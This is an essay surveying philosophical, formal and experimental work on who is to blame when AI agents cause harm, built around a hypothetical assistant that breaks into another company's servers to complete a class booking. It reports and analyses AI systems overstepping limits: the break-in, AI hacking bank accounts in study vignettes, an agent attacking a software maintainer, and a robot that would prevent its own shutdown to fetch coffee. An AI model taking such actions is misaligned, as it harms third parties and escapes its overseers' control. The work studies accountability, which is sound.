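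They also deny that learning machines created the culpability gap. Large bureaucracies already had it, because so many people contribute to a decision that each has an excuse. They give the example of an automated car, which involves the driver, the car maker, two software companies, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. AI makes such networks larger and harder to understand.

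They themselves propose designing the whole arrangement of people, institutions and machines for "meaningful human control", so that it responds to relevant human reasons and suits people's actual abilities. This is a sensible aim for the future, but it does not yet establish who is to blame when an existing system falls short.

### Mindless moral agents

Much of this dispute depends on what an agent is. Sparrow assumes that if an act is truly a machine's own, nobody else can be responsible for it. Other philosophers reject this assumption in different ways.

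Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that a system can be a moral agent without being morally responsible for its actions. They call a system an agent if it interacts with its environment, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the level of detail at which one describes it. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no mind, feelings or free will. They compare it to a search-and-rescue dog, which does good without being morally responsible for it.

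On this view, Alice's assistant could be "accountable" for the break-in but not responsible for it. Floridi and Sanders use "accountable" to mean that the system was the source of a morally bad action (Bovens uses it to mean having to explain oneself to a forum). The proper response is to modify, disconnect or delete the system. The advantage is that people can condemn what a machine did, and act on that judgement, even before they know whether any person was at fault. But one may wonder what "moral agent" adds to "cause of harm", since people also repair or scrap faulty brakes without calling them moral agents.

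Floridi later described AI as "agency without intelligence", because it can complete tasks successfully without the understanding that people would need for them. *Asymmetric Communication* finds this description valuable but incomplete, because it does not explain how a machine's output comes to count as a reason or a commitment among people. The paper argues that making a commitment means taking part in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you. No test result could show that a machine takes part in such a practice, so better models would not undermine the claim, but no experiment could count against it either. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system a place in such a practice.

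### People and artefacts acting together

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, agree that artefacts contribute to actions, but only together with people. Their example is the software that Volkswagen put in its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. It detected when a car was being tested and reduced the emissions, which otherwise reached up to 40 times the legal limit. They say that the software had causal agency because it affected what happened, and that the managers and engineers also had intentional agency because they acted on intentions.

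Neither kind of agency explains the Volkswagen fraud by itself, so Johnson and Verdicchio combine them in "triadic agency". Its three parts are the users who want something done, the designers who make an artefact to do it, and the artefact. "User" means whoever commissions the artefact, which here is Volkswagen's management, not the drivers. All three parts produced the fraud, but only the people are responsible for it. An artefact can therefore contribute to an action without reducing people's responsibility for it.

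They then imagine that an advanced AI replaces the engineers and devises the cheating software itself. The managers are still users, but one must also look at an earlier triad, in which people commissioned and designed the AI, and ask whether anyone told it to obey the law or considered whether it would work in areas where the law mattered. They expect the chain to lead back to people, however long it becomes.

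Tracing an AI system's actions back to people may not identify anyone at fault, because its designers might have taken every reasonable precaution. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that responsibility becomes harder to assign as the distance between people and the system's actions grows. Their reason for restricting responsibility to people, that it motivates them to behave well, is also open to question. If penalties could also change how an AI system behaved, as Arbel and colleagues hope, the same reason would apply to the system. Johnson and Verdicchio would reply that software has no intentions, but they admit they cannot rule out its having them one day.

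*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) also places responsibility with people and institutions. It argues this by comparing AI with early automata and mythical figures such as the Golem, and finds that all of them have limited autonomy, act on delegated authority and depend on human oversight. These parallels show that people have long worried about artificial servants, but they do not establish who is to blame when one does something its owner could not have expected.

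### Companies as a model for AI

Christian List starts from agents that are neither people nor machines. In earlier work with Pettit, he argued that a company can have a view that most of its members reject. Suppose that three directors have to decide whether to release an AI agent, and that they all think it should be released only if it is safe and the monitoring works:

| Director | Is the agent safe? | Does the monitoring work? | Release it? |
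|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a company's three directors vote separately on two conditions for releasing an agent, and the company releases it if both conditions pass. The company can then release the agent even though two of the three directors are against it. Each director can truthfully say that the decision was not simply theirs. List and Pettit conclude that the company itself can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgements about what is right, and controls what it does.

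List applies this to AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). AI systems are also non-human agents that pursue goals, so he tentatively accepts that some could meet the same conditions. He suggests that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if some person or organisation has taken over the liability. This would close the gap by design. (Whether the law should treat an AI system as a person is a further question.)

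A company, however, can form moral judgements because it has members who understand reasons and can feel ashamed of what they did. It also has money to pay a fine and people who notice the loss. Alice's assistant has none of these. The analogy works better for the whole organisation that made and runs the assistant. Y could be responsible as a company even if no single employee was at fault.

### Agency as a status that people confer

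Timaite and Castelle reject the search for properties that make a system an agent. To see what computer scientists had meant by the word, they searched Google Scholar for terms such as "AI agent", read the most cited works, and followed citations in both directions. They then selected a small number of typical definitions and compared six from the 1990s in a table.

Their criteria come from the linguistic anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe agency in terms of flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means being subject to praise or blame from others, being entitled to act, and having obligations.

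All six definitions included control and composition. Only one, by the multi-agent researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, also included anticipation and obligation, and none included entitlement or praise and blame. Timaite and Castelle conclude that the field's idea of agency is incoherent because, in their view, something is an agent only if others hold it to account.

The comparison supports the weaker conclusion that these six definitions, like the formal ones in decision theory, do not settle who can be blamed. The six were chosen by judgement, so they are not a representative sample. The people who wrote them were mostly trying to build programs that could cope with a changing environment. They had no need to mention blame, and leaving it out is not a contradiction.

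They warn that companies could shift blame by calling their products agents, but this would work only if people overlooked that point. Timaite and Castelle call the use of legal personhood to avoid liability "agency washing".

One difficulty with their theory is that if agency is a status that people confer, a successful marketing campaign could make a product an agent. They accept something similar when they write that language models really are agents for safety researchers, because the researchers treat them as agents. To rule out the marketing case, they need to explain who may confer the status and on what grounds. They point to licensing as a model. California has both granted and withdrawn permission for self-driving cars to operate, and a regulator that grants such permission can require a company to take responsibility for the cars.

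### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person, which is the opposite of a responsibility gap. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame for behaviour they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

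One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators thought a valve had closed because a light on their panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which automation had left them little practice. In both cases, investigators or the press emphasized the mistakes people made, but Elish argues that the design of the system had made those mistakes likely.

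Not every operator who gets the blame is a crumple zone. A pilot who ignores a clear warning may deserve the blame. The difference depends on what the person could see, how much time they had, and whether they had the authority and skill to intervene. Alice would clearly be a crumple zone if everyone blamed her because of Y's notice.

Moral crumple zones and responsibility gaps can have the same origin. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that when nobody is a fitting target of blame, people may want a scapegoat more. Sparrow saw this danger for the officer who deploys an autonomous weapon. The army could always hold him responsible, but it might then punish him for something he could not control. The "blank check" proposal avoids some of this unfairness because a person of high standing agrees to the role beforehand. That defense applies much less to a low-ranking operator who has to accept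 such a role to keep her job.

### Can a system make accountability impossible?

Nguyen and colleagues go further than those who see accountability as difficult, arguing that some arrangements of people, machines and institutions make it unachievable "regardless of effort". They call this constitutive unaccountability. They reason that being accountable is a position, like being a company director, which institutions create and give to those who can justify their conduct, accept judgement and face consequences. If nobody in an arrangement can do these things, there is no one to hold to account.

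Researchers searched one database for work on AI or algorithms that used words like "unaccountable", and selected 15 papers. They also reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals that they had conducted for a broader project. From the papers and interviews, they derived 20 conditions that can make AI unaccountable, in nine categories. These include responsibility that spreads across many firms, systems that nobody can explain, and people who are formally responsible but lack the authority to intervene. The conditions may reinforce one another. For example, commercial pressure encourages secrecy, which makes a system harder to explain.

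Nguyen and colleagues turned each of the 20 conditions into a question about OpenClaw and answered them using its documentation, a security analysis and a report of the attack on the software maintainer. They found that 17 of the conditions were present. In that incident the agent had a human-like identity online and its operator could not be identified for more than a week, so people could see only the agent. This reverses the usual worry that people will blame a machine even though they know who is behind it.

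The phrase "regardless of effort" overstates the framework's claim. Nguyen and colleagues mean that no effort can succeed while the arrangement stays as it is, and they accept that existing measures or new rules would resolve most of the conditions. Requiring operators to register their agents, for instance, would have made the operator in the OpenClaw case much easier to find. In their view, only the machine's own incapacities, such as its inability to feel remorse, are beyond any reform.

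But those incapacities do not show that no person can answer for the machine. Several of the 20 questions are about whether the AI system has legal personhood, has the characteristics of a natural person, or can understand consequences. The answers would be the same for a lift, yet people readily hold its manufacturer or the building's owner accountable. A count of 17 out of 20 is therefore a poor measure of how close OpenClaw is to having nobody accountable for it.

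The evidence also has limits, several of which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. A search for "unaccountable" tends to find authors who already believe that accountability fails. One researcher coded all the interviews, although the others reviewed the results. Each link between conditions had to be described in at least three passages, which shows that people believe in the link but not that it exists. OpenClaw was an extreme choice, and the framework would be more convincing if it gave a clearly different result for a closely regulated medical device.

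The framework is more useful as a list of things to check before deployment. Y could have asked who could stop the assistant at midnight, and whether that person would know it had started breaking into a server. If there was no such person, Y could have changed the arrangement or kept the assistant away from other people's computers. Y did neither, so it could hardly use the lack of a responsible person as an excuse.

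## Computing responsibility and intention from causal models

Y could have kept the assistant away from other people's computers, and the model's developer could have trained the model not to break into servers. Deciding which company is more to blame requires comparing what each could have done and how much difference it would have made. Some computer scientists have developed formulas for making such comparisons using causal models.

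A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Some variables describe background conditions, and each of the others has an equation that gives its value from other variables. In Alice's case, let O be 1 if Z's service is down, K be 1 if Y's program blocks unfamiliar servers, and B be 1 if the assistant breaks in. A simple equation for B would be B = O × (1 − K), so the assistant breaks in if there is an outage and no block. To find out what would have happened if Y had installed a block, one sets K to 1, leaves everything else alone and solves the equation again, which gives B = 0. Researchers call setting a variable in this way an intervention.

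### Degree of responsibility

The simplest test of causation is whether the outcome would have occurred without the act. But if a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single vote passes this test, because the candidate would also have won by 10 to 1. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), therefore count a vote as a cause if it would become decisive after some change in the other votes. Its degree of responsibility is

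1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make it decisive. In the 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, k is 0 for everyone in the majority, so each of them has a degree of 1, and the losing voters have 0. These degrees are not shares of a whole, since the six winners' degrees add up to 6.

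If every condition for the break-in was necessary, each has a degree of 1, including Z's maintenance. The degrees are lower for safeguards that work only together. Suppose the break-in would have failed only if the browser tool had blocked the attack and Y's program had also required approval, and neither did. Neither safeguard would have made a difference alone, so each omission has a degree of 1/2. If the browser-tool firm had done its part, Y's degree would be 1. Y is less responsible because another firm also failed, and Z might not accept that as an excuse.

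The degree of responsibility also depends on how one models the events. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the model has variables only for the two throws and the broken bottle, each child has a degree of 1/2. If it also has variables for whose rock hits the bottle, Billy's degree drops to 0 and Suzy's rises to 1. Suzy's degree returns to 1/2 if one excludes the possibility that Billy, who never misses, throws and misses.

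The degree of responsibility doesn't depend on what anyone believed. Chockler and Halpern account for beliefs with a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility that someone could expect to have, given what they believed before acting. For example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one of them has live bullets but not which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave people's intentions and what else they could have done out of this measure, though they consider both necessary for a moral judgement.

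### Blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the alternatives. Let a be what someone did and a′ something else they could have done. Let P(harm | a) be the probability of the harm if they do a, and let c(a) be the cost of a to them, such as effort, time or danger. The blameworthiness of a compared with a′ is

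[P(harm | a) − P(harm | a′)] × [N − (c(a′) − c(a))] / N.

If a′ would not have reduced the risk, the first factor is 0. If a′ would have cost no more than a, the second is 1. N is a number larger than the cost of any available act, and the larger it is, the less costs matter. One calculates the product for every alternative and takes the highest result.

The formula includes costs because of cases like Bob's. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. By doing nothing, he raised the chance of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but people would hardly blame him, and with a suitable N his score is close to 0.

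Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge people by the probabilities they should have had in mind, which may differ from the ones they did. A drunk driver may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely, and a doctor may not know about a side effect because he was too lazy to read the warning. The formula does not specify what probabilities they should have had.

### The class booking in numbers

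All the numbers in the following table are invented. The harm is the assistant breaking into another company's servers, and the probabilities assume an outage like Z's. The alternatives for the two companies and Alice come from IMDA's list of measures that each could reasonably have taken. N is 100.

| Party | What it did | Alternative | Chance of a break-in | Extra cost of the alternative | Blameworthiness |
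|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Gave the model ordinary safety training | Train it specifically against break-ins | 10%, or 2% with the alternative | 20 | 0.064 |
| Y | Relied on a warning | Make the program stop for approval | 10%, or 1% | 10 | 0.081 |
| Alice | Gave her instruction and went to sleep | Stay up and watch | 1%, or 0% | 30 | 0.007 |
| Assistant | Attacked the servers | Wait for the service to return | 90%, or 0% | 10 | 0.81 |

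For the developer, the calculation is (0.10 − 0.02) × (100 − 20)/100 = 0.064. Alice's estimate of the risk is lower than the companies' because she knows less about the model. This fits a suggestion in IMDA's discussion that courts could judge someone like her by what a reasonable non-technical user would do. The assistant's figure is 90% instead of 100% because its attack might have failed. Its cost falls on Alice, who might lose her place in the class.

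Now suppose the developer had tested the model before release and found that it broke into servers in 60% of such outages. If the extra training would still have prevented four out of five break-ins, the developer's blameworthiness is (0.60 − 0.12) × 0.8 = 0.384, six times as high as before. The developer's degree of responsibility has not changed, because it released the same model and the same break-in followed. If the developer should have run the tests but didn't, one can still use the 60% figure and get the same blameworthiness.

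The scores also depend on what the developer tells Y. If Y knew about the 60% rate and still relied on a warning, its score rises to (0.60 − 0.06) × 0.9 = 0.486. If the developer could reasonably expect Y to respond by adding the approval step, the developer would have expected break-ins in only 6% of outages, or 1.2% with the extra training. Its own score then falls to 0.048 × 0.8 = 0.038. A specific disclosure can therefore move most of the blame to a company that ignores it, but Y's warning to Alice was too vague to have this effect.

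### When several parties could have acted together

The formula evaluates one party at a time and takes everyone else's behaviour as given. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) illustrates the problem with 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects many others to overfish anyway, so he does too, and the fish die out. Since no fisherman could have made much difference alone, each has a blameworthiness close to 0, although together they are clearly to blame.

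The same can happen to the companies behind an assistant. Suppose the only effective safeguard requires the developer to train the model to flag high-impact actions and Y's program to stop at every flag. If each company expects the other not to do its part, its own part is useless and its score is 0.

Friedenberg and Halpern first calculate the group's blameworthiness, taking into account the cost of coordinating, and then divide it among the parties using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Each party's share is the average amount it adds to the group's blameworthiness when it joins, taken over every possible joining order. If the two halves together would have reduced the risk from 10% to 1% at a total cost of 30, the group's blameworthiness is 0.09 × 0.7 = 0.063. Whichever company joins last adds the whole amount, so each gets about 0.03.

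Members of a group do not always bear equal shares of its blame. In one of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, five members of a seven-person committee vote against a bill that needs four votes. The members could have put pressure on one another, and each could have changed her own vote at some cost. A member whose cost of changing her vote was 2,000 has a blameworthiness of about 0.07, while one whose cost was 500 has about 0.12. Friedenberg and Halpern show that only the Shapley value satisfies three conditions, one of which is that the individual shares add up to the group's blame. Some philosophers reject this condition. David Cooper compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which cannot be divided among the ingredients.

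### Intention as a reason for acting

None of these scores depends on what anyone was trying to do. The companies get positive scores for a break-in that neither wanted. Someone can also intend a harm and have a blameworthiness of 0. If Jones poisons Smith, but a third man would certainly have made Jones shoot Smith otherwise, Jones could not have reduced the chance of Smith's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result and define intention separately.

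Their idea is that someone intends to affect an outcome if they would have had no reason to act as they did had that outcome been settled anyway. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, develop this into a definition for AI systems. An agent that does a intends an outcome if some alternative a′ would have been at least as good for it, had a′ been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In symbols, with U for utility,

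E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with the outcome fixed as it would be under a].

If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys a neighbour's car, he intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knows it will burn.

Suppose Alice's assistant gives a booking a utility of 1 and the trouble of breaking in a utility of −0.05. It expects to get her details with probability 0.9 if it breaks in and 0.2 if it waits, and it can always make the booking once it has the details. Breaking in then has an expected utility of 0.85, and waiting has 0.2. If waiting were guaranteed to produce the details whenever a break-in would, its expected utility would rise to 0.9, making it better than breaking in, so the assistant intended to get the details. If waiting were guaranteed to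 expose other people's documents, its expected utility would still be 0.2 and breaking in would still be better, so the assistant did not intend the leak.

Both papers refine the definition for people who act for several reasons. Someone may give to charity to help others, impress friends and save tax, but would keep the money if giving brought only one of these benefits. The outcomes they intended are the smallest set that, if guaranteed anyway, would remove their reason to give. This set excludes side effects such as a subscription to the charity's newsletter.

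Ward and colleagues also correct a mistake in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which says that someone who intends to affect an outcome intends to bring about the best version of it that they think possible. For example, a program might recommend addictive videos to keep people watching. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which is even better for the program's score. The older definition implies that the program intends people to watch only when they are asleep, although it can't make them fall asleep. Ward and colleagues restrict the guarantee to circumstances in which the act makes a difference, and prove that an agent can intend only what its decision causes according to its own model of the world.

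Their definition also covers means to an end. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and, if necessary, to prevent people from switching it off. Likewise, the assistant intended to get into Z's servers because that was how it would get the details. MacDermott and colleagues' goal-directedness score does not identify which effects of a choice were reasons for making it.

### Tests on language models

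Nobody can directly observe a language model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues propose testing its behaviour by bringing about the outcome in advance and checking whether the system still does the same thing. They prove that this test agrees with their definition of intention if the system always adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. One program was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. A program trained with coins in many places changed its route, which suggests that it intended to get the coin.

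Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, by changing its prompt. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 said to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, they told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped once the user had said the word, and kept trying if the user said "apple" instead. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

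A further test shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the method implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or the mention may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm.

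This is a general difficulty with changing a prompt, because a sentence that settles an outcome also gives the model other information. The GPT-4 tests demonstrate the behavior on a few prompts but don't measure how often it occurs. A different reply also counts as a different policy in these tests, and by that standard a thermostat that switches off the heating in a warm room might qualify as intending to warm it.

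Y could run a better test because it controls the assistant's surroundings. It could repeat the midnight booking many times on dummy servers, sometimes with Alice's details already in the assistant's memory. If the assistant attacked the servers only when the details were missing, it probably did so to get them. Y should avoid mentioning break-ins in the prompt, since that alone might prevent the attacks.

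### Responsibility by position

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) assigns responsibility without probabilities. It uses promise theory, an approach to systems whose parts make their own decisions. The theory's basic rule is: "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent other than itself." From this Burgess derives the Downstream Principle, which makes whoever receives an offer responsible for accepting it. For example, if one person throws a ball to another, the second person decides whether to catch it.

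In an AI agent, the language model only returns text. The scaffold, which Burgess calls the agent, receives the text and decides whether to act on it. This makes the scaffold the focal point of responsibility for the service, as a proxy for its designer's intent. It has to protect the user and fix any problems that affect third parties. In Alice's case, this suggests that Y is responsible, because it built most of the scaffold.

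In the calculation above, the developer's blameworthiness rose sixfold when it knew more about the risk. On Burgess's account, the scaffold remains the focal point whatever the developer knew, although evidence of negligence could shift the balance of blame. This account is easier to apply because nobody has to agree on probabilities, but it may place too little blame on a developer that hid a known danger from Y.

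The scaffold also may not decide anything. If Y's program carries out every click the model outputs, it can block a click only if Y has written a check into it. Y made that choice when it designed the program, and whether Y is to blame for leaving out the check depends on what it could have foreseen. The Downstream Principle would also have odd results if it applied to everybody. Z's servers were downstream of the attack, but the failure of Z's defences does not mean that Z accepted the break-in.

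Burgess gives the user final responsibility for using the service and the agent's owner ultimate responsibility for the agent, but does not say who should pay if they disagree. Burgess concedes that a chain of responsibility among many agents may have no unique end.

### What the numbers leave open

The choice of variables can determine whether a harm counts as intended. In a version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits and kills a man and stops before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the person who diverted the trolley intended to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable stands for both, they intended his death. Similarly, in Alice's case, the assistant intended the leak if one variable stands for both opening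 Z's servers and exposing the documents on them. It seems reasonable to use separate variables for two events if one could have happened without the other, but Y and Z might disagree about whether that was possible.

The choice of N, the cost scale, can change who is more to blame. If Alice had shared Y's estimate that the assistant breaks in during 10% of outages, her blameworthiness would be 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.07, slightly more than the developer's original 0.064. If N is 40 instead of 100, hers falls to 0.025 and the developer's to 0.04. The facts of the case don't determine N, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that people will also disagree about what a reasonable person's probabilities and utilities should be. One could report a range of results instead of a single number, which would show whether any one company is more to blame than the others throughout the range.

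The assistant has by far the highest score in the table, but this does not show that it deserves blame. The calculation assumes that it had a choice, since Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set aside the question of free will. Their definition also makes someone who diverts a trolley from five people to one fully blameworthy for the one death, even though most people would not blame them. One could also calculate a score for Matthias's lift by comparing the floor it went to with the floor where the executive was waiting. Computed intention doesn't show that a system deserves blame either, because a system can act for a reason without being able to understand why the act was wrong.

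## Experiments on how people divide blame between AI, user and developer

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gave Alice's assistant by far the highest score and Alice almost none. Psychologists have tested how ordinary people divide blame in such cases, usually by having them read a short story about a harm and rate everyone involved. This has some practical importance because jurors are ordinary people and courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a loss.

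### Five studies about a hacked bank

The stories closest to Alice's case appear in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). In them, a man called Henry Brown asks a general-purpose AI to "generate money quickly", and it hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank. Carro and Lagnado recruited native English speakers in the UK and the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the loss. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without that party.

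The first study had 50 participants, and the others had about 160 each. Each participant read only one version of the story. The table shows the average rating for causing the loss, then the average rating for blame.

| Study | Story | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Henry sets the goal, the AI chooses the means | 42 / 45 | 80 / 78 | – |
| 2 | Henry sets the goal and the means | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 | – |
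| 2 | Henry sets only the goal | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | – |
| 2 | The AI sets both | 48 / 49 | 78 / 73 | – |
| 3 | The AI tells Henry to hack the bank | 84 / 87 | 56 / 57 | – |
| 3 | The AI tells Henry to make money, and he chooses the means | 93 / 94 | 27 / 26 | – |
| 4 | Henry sets the goal and the means | 86 / 88 | 54 / 49 | 78 / 78 |
| 4 | Henry sets only the goal | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | 82 / 82 |
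| 5 | Henry sets the goal and the means | 89 / 93 | Model 52 / 48, tool 57 / 50 | – |
| 5 | Henry sets only the goal | 25 / 28 | Model 69 / 70, tool 78 / 79 | – |

In the first study, people thought the AI had caused the loss much more than Henry had. The second study shows that this depends on who chose the crime. When Henry told the AI to get the money by infiltrating the bank, people gave him higher ratings than the AI, although the AI still carried out the attack.

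Whether the AI also chose its own goal made no measurable difference. In the version where it did, Henry tells the AI about his political plans, and it decides that money would increase its influence. With just over 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference. The ratings are also easier to interpret relative to each other than as absolute levels of blame, because Henry got 49 for blame in this version although he had only talked about his plans.

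Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. Participants gave Henry 87 for blame when he followed an order to hack the bank, but gave the AI only 47 when it followed the same order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a machine as less free to refuse, which is also Porter and colleagues' reason for denying that AI systems can be to blame. But the participants never rated anyone's freedom or control, so this explanation remains a guess. When the instruction left the means open, whoever did the hacking got most of the blame, though Henry still got more than the AI had in the same role (94 against 74).

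### A developer, and an AI in two parts

The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Henry orders the attack, the developer had found in tests that the AI could identify ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other version, the developer had not tested the AI enough, and Henry was out grocery shopping while the AI worked. People blamed the developer heavily in both versions. In the second, they blamed the developer more than the AI (82 versus 68), although one sentence in the paper suggests the opposite.

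Carro and Lagnado compared these ratings with those from the second study to see how the developer's presence changed them. When Henry set only the goal, his causal rating was 13 points lower with a developer in the story. The AI's was 6 points lower, not a statistically significant change. They conclude that the developer reduces the user's responsibility but not the AI's. However, the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant either.

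The second study's story also said that Henry wanted the money for a political campaign, a detail missing from the first and fourth studies. His causal rating was only 42 in the first study, and just 4 points lower in the fourth, which added a developer. Much of the apparent effect of adding a developer may therefore come from the campaign, which perhaps made Henry look more ambitious. Participants in the fourth study were also almost nine years older on average than those in the second.

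The same problem affects the last study, which divides the AI into a language model that plans and an "agentic tool" that acts. When Henry set only the goal, his causal rating was 25, half his rating in the second study, but the drop is smaller if measured from 42. Carro and Lagnado suspect that people spread responsibility more thinly when a story has more parties, even when they aren't asked to divide a fixed total. They also report that splitting the AI lowered its causal rating from 80 to 69. But 69 is the rating for the language model alone. They say they used the average of the model and the tool, which would be about 74.

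People held the tool slightly more responsible than the model when the AI had chosen the means. The tool in the story "autonomously" gets hold of passwords and transfers the money, and people may have been reacting to the word "autonomously". The browser tool in Alice's case only carries out the model's clicks, so the finding may not apply to the firm that supplied it.

In the fourth study, people put the chance of the loss at 59 out of 100 even if Henry had never ordered the attack, yet they rated him 86 for causing it. Their causal rating therefore depended on more than whether the loss would have occurred without him. They may have rated him highly because he wanted the crime to happen, in which case their judgement of causation already included some blame.

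### Robots and cars

Earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. Some of the first used physical robots. According to *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Hinds and others found that people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for a failed task. Kim and Hinds found that people gave a robot more blame or credit when it behaved autonomously, even if that behaviour did not directly affect the result.

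In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) ran two online experiments with 316 participants on a dilemma in which either a robot or a person could sacrifice one life to save four. People expected the sacrifice more strongly from the robot. Malle and Scheutz reported three later studies of the same dilemma in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*. People blamed robots more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed humans more for acting.

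One explanation is that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) bases this conclusion on more than 80 randomised experiments. But it can't be the whole explanation, because *Innocence over utilitarianism* found that people also consider who is to blame. In its eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, a robot had to choose whom to rescue and could not do nothing. People judged it more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident, even though this saved fewer lives. Intentions also seem to matter when a machine commits a crime. When Carro and Lagnado's first participants explained their ratings, they mentioned intention or foresight in 26% of their answers and a broken norm in 18%.

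Studies of automated cars conflict more directly. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two of them. Awad and others found in 2020 that when a human and an automated system shared the driving and both made a mistake, people blamed the system less than the human. Franklin and others found in 2021 that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. The results probably differ because the first study put a careless human in the same car, so people had someone else to blame.

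Another conflict is smaller than it looks. In 2021, Stuart and Kneer asked people about a robot, a corporation or a person that knowingly risked causing serious harm. Carro and Lagnado cite this experiment as showing that the robot got less blame, but the differences were fairly small, and Stuart and Kneer described blame as relatively similar for all three.

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. In its experiments, people blamed whoever had violated a norm, whether human or machine, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. The results on dilemmas make sense if blame follows norms. People expect a robot, but not a human, to sacrifice one person for four, so only the robot violates a norm by doing nothing.

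This doesn't explain why people blamed Henry so much more than the AI for obeying the same order. Meier and colleagues limit their conclusion to machines that people see as autonomous, and people may not see an AI that follows an order to hack a bank that way. But people also blamed Henry more when he and the AI had each chosen their own means, so autonomy may not explain the whole difference.

### Separate ratings and shares of a fixed total

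The response format also matters. Carro and Lagnado let people rate each party separately, so every party could get 100. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, instead asked 180 people to divide 100% of the responsibility among an AI, its programmer, its company and the government. The AI got about 8%, the programmer 40%, the company 35% and the government 17%.

In the goal-only version of Carro and Lagnado's fourth study, the AI got 68 for blame even though the story included a developer who got even more. This suggests that people don't blame an AI only when nobody else is available. The difference from Joo's results probably has more to do with the fixed total and with what the AI did. Joo's stories were based on real incidents, such as a photo program that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. That program made an ugly mistake, whereas the AI in Carro and Lagnado's study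 chose a crime as a means to an end.

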